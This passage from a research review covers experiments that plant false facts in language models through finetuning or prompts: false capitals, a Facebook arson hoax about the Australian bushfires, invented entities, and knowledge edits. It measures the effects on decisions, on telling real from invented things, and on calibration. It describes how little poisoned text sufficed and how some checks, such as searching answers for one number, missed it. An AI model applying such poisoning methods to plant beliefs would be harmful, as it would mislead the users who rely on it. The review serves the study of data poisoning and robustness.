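A model can also pass the direct test but make worse decisions. After 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training switched the smallest model from a correct pick to the false capital, and 12 of the 18 such boards for the next smallest. In these cases, the smallest model's preference for the true capital had nearly disappeared, which a test that records only the preferred capital can't show.

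Training on false information lowered game accuracy in every model, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Gemma 2 lost the most, although the false capital gained only 10.3 points. If a model's answers fit the true capital on some questions and the false one on others, a third card may match them equally well. Someone who saw only that the model picked this card would have no reason to connect the choice with the original falsehood.

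After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5 9B scored 4.4 points lower on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge than it had before. But it scored only 0.3 points lower than a control model trained on true capitals, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training itself.

### Correcting the fact

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair a Qwen model by training it on the correct capitals. In one version of the experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the repaired model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models trained only on true statements before the same corrective training picked the right card in 88.4% of games.

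The repaired model's answers had become almost random. It said "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. It wasn't acting on the old falsehood, because the false capital won only 25 of 825 boards. Instead, it had apparently lost the ability to use what it knew about capitals in this kind of question. The corrective training seems to have caused some of the damage, since it lowered game accuracy more than the same amount of training on unrelated facts did.

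This result comes from only three runs of one model, and the effect was much milder when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. In that case, game accuracy after the repair was 82.7%, and in some runs the model did better than its counterpart trained on true statements. Falsehoods on the web usually appear alongside accurate text, so the milder result probably better represents their effect.

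Further training that left out the affected countries didn't remove the falsehoods. Over 2,048 updates, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, though this was a short run compared with pretraining.

### What a model kept from real Facebook posts

Besides the artificial capitals, Tian and Rizoiu used a false claim that had spread on Facebook in January 2020, that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, some of whom received only cautions, and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

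The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, three times each. They then asked each trained model 12 questions about the fires, which gave 36 answers per condition. The models trained on the false posts asserted in 15 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three answers after the corrected posts and one after the neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to the ten questions that didn't mention arson. The models repeated the claim most often when asked for a public briefing, in seven out of nine answers.

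The 100 false passages came to only about 4,500 tokens, or 1.76% of the training text, whereas Slocum and colleagues typically needed at least a million tokens before a model favoured a planted claim. But this experiment didn't test whether the model would defend a claim under challenge, which is a stronger sign of belief than asserting it in a briefing. The model was also tiny by current standards, and its results ranged from two to eight assertions out of 12 across training runs.

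Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. Others said police had arrested 13 or 133 people, so a developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones. To find out what had taught the model the arson story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately.

| Number in passages | Wording in passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
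|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each row covers only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording is too large to dismiss. A fact-check that corrects only the number would have left the arson story in place.

The number also affected decisions. In the original experiment, the researchers asked how many people police had charged and applied a rule that depended on whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100. As training on the false posts continued, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, while wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Most of the replies that had said 183 now said 133, which still exceeds both limits. The false posts weren't the only cause of wrong decisions, since models trained on neutral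 text ended with 68 and those trained on corrected posts with 48. None of the fully trained models gave the true figure of 24.

Information in the prompt helped more than the corrected training did. When the prompt explained the difference between charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on false posts said that people had been arrested for arson, although three still got the number of charges wrong.

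### Telling real things from invented ones

Sutradhar and Roger, whose finetuned models became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, measured the change with a score called reality separation. They asked whether something was real or fictional, started the answer with "It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional")).

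Reality separation is the average p for real things minus the average p for fictional ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means none. Each fictional thing, such as the invented mineral orrenite, had a real counterpart, in this case olivine. The finetuned rows below are averages over 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained on documents about a different false claim.

| Fictional things | Model | Average p, real things | Average p, fictional things | Reality separation |
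|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Newly invented | Finetuned | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Well-known fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Well-known fiction | Finetuned | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |

The finetuned models remained confident that real things were real but became much more likely to accept invented ones as real. Well-known fiction such as Hogwarts was far less affected, presumably because the models had learned from many documents that it was fiction. A newly invented disease is more like orrenite than Hogwarts. Still, the average of 0.343 is below one half, so the models leaned towards "fictional" overall.

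Nutter and colleagues made a second measurement, which they call "reality drift". Qwen3-14B's separation between real and made-up things, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 87.3 to 67.4 on average after finetuning on one of five false claims. It fell much further, from 87.4 to 31.4, when the documents instead described an AI model with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 78.0 to 22.6 in the same kind of experiment.

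Both studies found an effect in the same direction, but the finding that the model stays confident in real things may depend on the method. When Nutter and colleagues used probes of the model's internal activity instead of its next word, the gap between real and made-up things shrank mostly because real things scored lower. The average probability of being real fell from 76% to 60% for real things and rose from 45% to 50% for made-up things.

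The documents may do less harm if a model is trained on them before it learns to be an assistant. Nutter and colleagues mixed them into an earlier stage of training and then taught the model to follow instructions. The resulting model had learned the invented names in the documents, but it rated made-up things only five points more likely to be real than a control model did. Web hoaxes also come before instruction training, so they may cause less of this damage than the finetuning results suggest. The comparison used one model and far less instruction training than a commercial product gets.

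Training on the false claims also made the model's preferences less consistent. Nutter and colleagues offered it pairs of items and estimated the probability P that it would choose the first. They scored each pair as |2P − 1|, which is 0 if the model chooses each item half the time and 0.8 if it chooses the same item 90% of the time. The average score fell from 0.653 to 0.306. It fell only to 0.601 with their method, which trains the pretrained version and transfers the changes to the chat model. Most of this loss therefore seems to come from finetuning a finished chat model, regardless of what the documents contain.

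### Do related claims change as well?

A model that accepts a false claim should become more likely to accept other claims that would follow from it. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a study posted online, tested this with three false claims in Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. One claim was that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, which would make it more likely that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. Probes estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how true each model represented the claim itself, 20 related statements and the opposites of those statements to be.

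| False claim | Model size | Change for the claim | Change for related statements | Change for their opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
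| Results in mathematics depend on location | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, related statements became more credible for all three claims. In the larger one, this happened only for the claim about mathematics. The credibility of unrelated statements stayed mostly the same in the larger model but not in the smaller one. With only two models and 20 statements per set, something other than size could explain the difference. The planet claim is a poor test in any case, because the probes rated it at 0.94 and 0.85 before any training, leaving little room for it to rise.

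Training on the false documents also narrowed the gap between plainly true and plainly false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 in the larger model. Training on ordinary conversations had almost no effect, which the study presents as evidence that false facts were responsible. But training on mathematics problems, which weren't false, reduced the gap to 0.75. An abrupt change of subject may therefore explain much of the effect.

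Statements that began near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle, so initial confidence didn't keep a belief from changing. The narrower gap might partly explain this too, although unrelated statements showed no such pattern.

### How firmly does a model hold a true answer?

Text in the prompt can also make a model less reliable on questions it normally gets right, even without training. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models prompts that listed 100 statements about things that don't exist, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. Some prompts used familiar fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, the cartoon character SpongeBob's home. Others used invented names, such as the city of Norminsk.

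When the prompt contained invented names, the typical model stopped accepting 51% to 53% of the true statements about cities that it had previously accepted, compared with 17% to 27% when the prompt contained familiar fiction. The models may have classified the familiar fiction as fiction and disregarded it. They may also have treated the invented statements as a sign that the question was about an imaginary world, which would make "neither" a reasonable answer.

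Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal this weakness. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

They then tested whether consistency across related questions could predict which answers would hold. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the corresponding shares for related questions. For example, if a model always names a scientist correctly, always gets two related questions right, and gets two others right half the time, its score is 1 × (1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 0.71.

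The score helped predict how well a model would hold on to a fact under pressure from other agents, but it was far from decisive. Depending on the model, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% of its original level on the highest-scoring third of facts, and by about 23% to 28% on the lowest-scoring third. If learned falsehoods behave the same way, an isolated joke should be easier to dislodge than a hoax with a detailed invented background. Xu and colleagues tested only true facts, so this is a guess.

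### Confidence and calibration

None of these measures is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They show which answer a model favours, how it treats invented things or how easily it changes its mind. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, calculate by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence:

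error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The model is overconfident by 15 points on the first group and perfectly calibrated on the second. The first group makes up 60 of the 100 answers, so the model's overall calibration error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

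Liu and colleagues measured how false passages in the context affect this error. They gave two models a passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two machine-written passages that supported a wrong answer. The false passages raised the error by 31.6% in one model and 35.1% in the other. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, even though the sources contradicted each other. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

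There is less evidence about changes to a model's parameters. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that directly editing facts in a model lowered its confidence relative to its accuracy, whereas one might expect a model that has absorbed a falsehood to become overconfident. But they counted the new answer as correct, so their result concerns the model's confidence in the edit rather than in something untrue.

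In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 false edits to a model, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with what it had learned about unedited facts. Among the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. With the gentlest editing method, the model's score on a broad knowledge test didn't change, so the test would not have revealed the problem.

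This is a serious loss for a product that answers only when its model is confident, but it concerns how confidence ranks the answers, not calibration. If a model halved every confidence it stated, its calibration would change but the ranking wouldn't. Anand also didn't test 1,000 true edits, so the damage may come from heavy editing rather than falsehood.

Nobody appears to have measured how a model's calibration changes after training on hoaxes or satire, or when real examples of either are in its context. Comparing overall calibration before and after would probably miss the effect of one hoax. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and one of them changes from right to wrong, the calibration error changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the new answer is absurd. Researchers would need to test questions about the hoax separately from unrelated ones.

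They would also need a control model with the same later training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that training to be an assistant raised one pretrained model's calibration error from 0.017 to 0.264. A chatbot can therefore be badly overconfident even if its training data contained no hoaxes.
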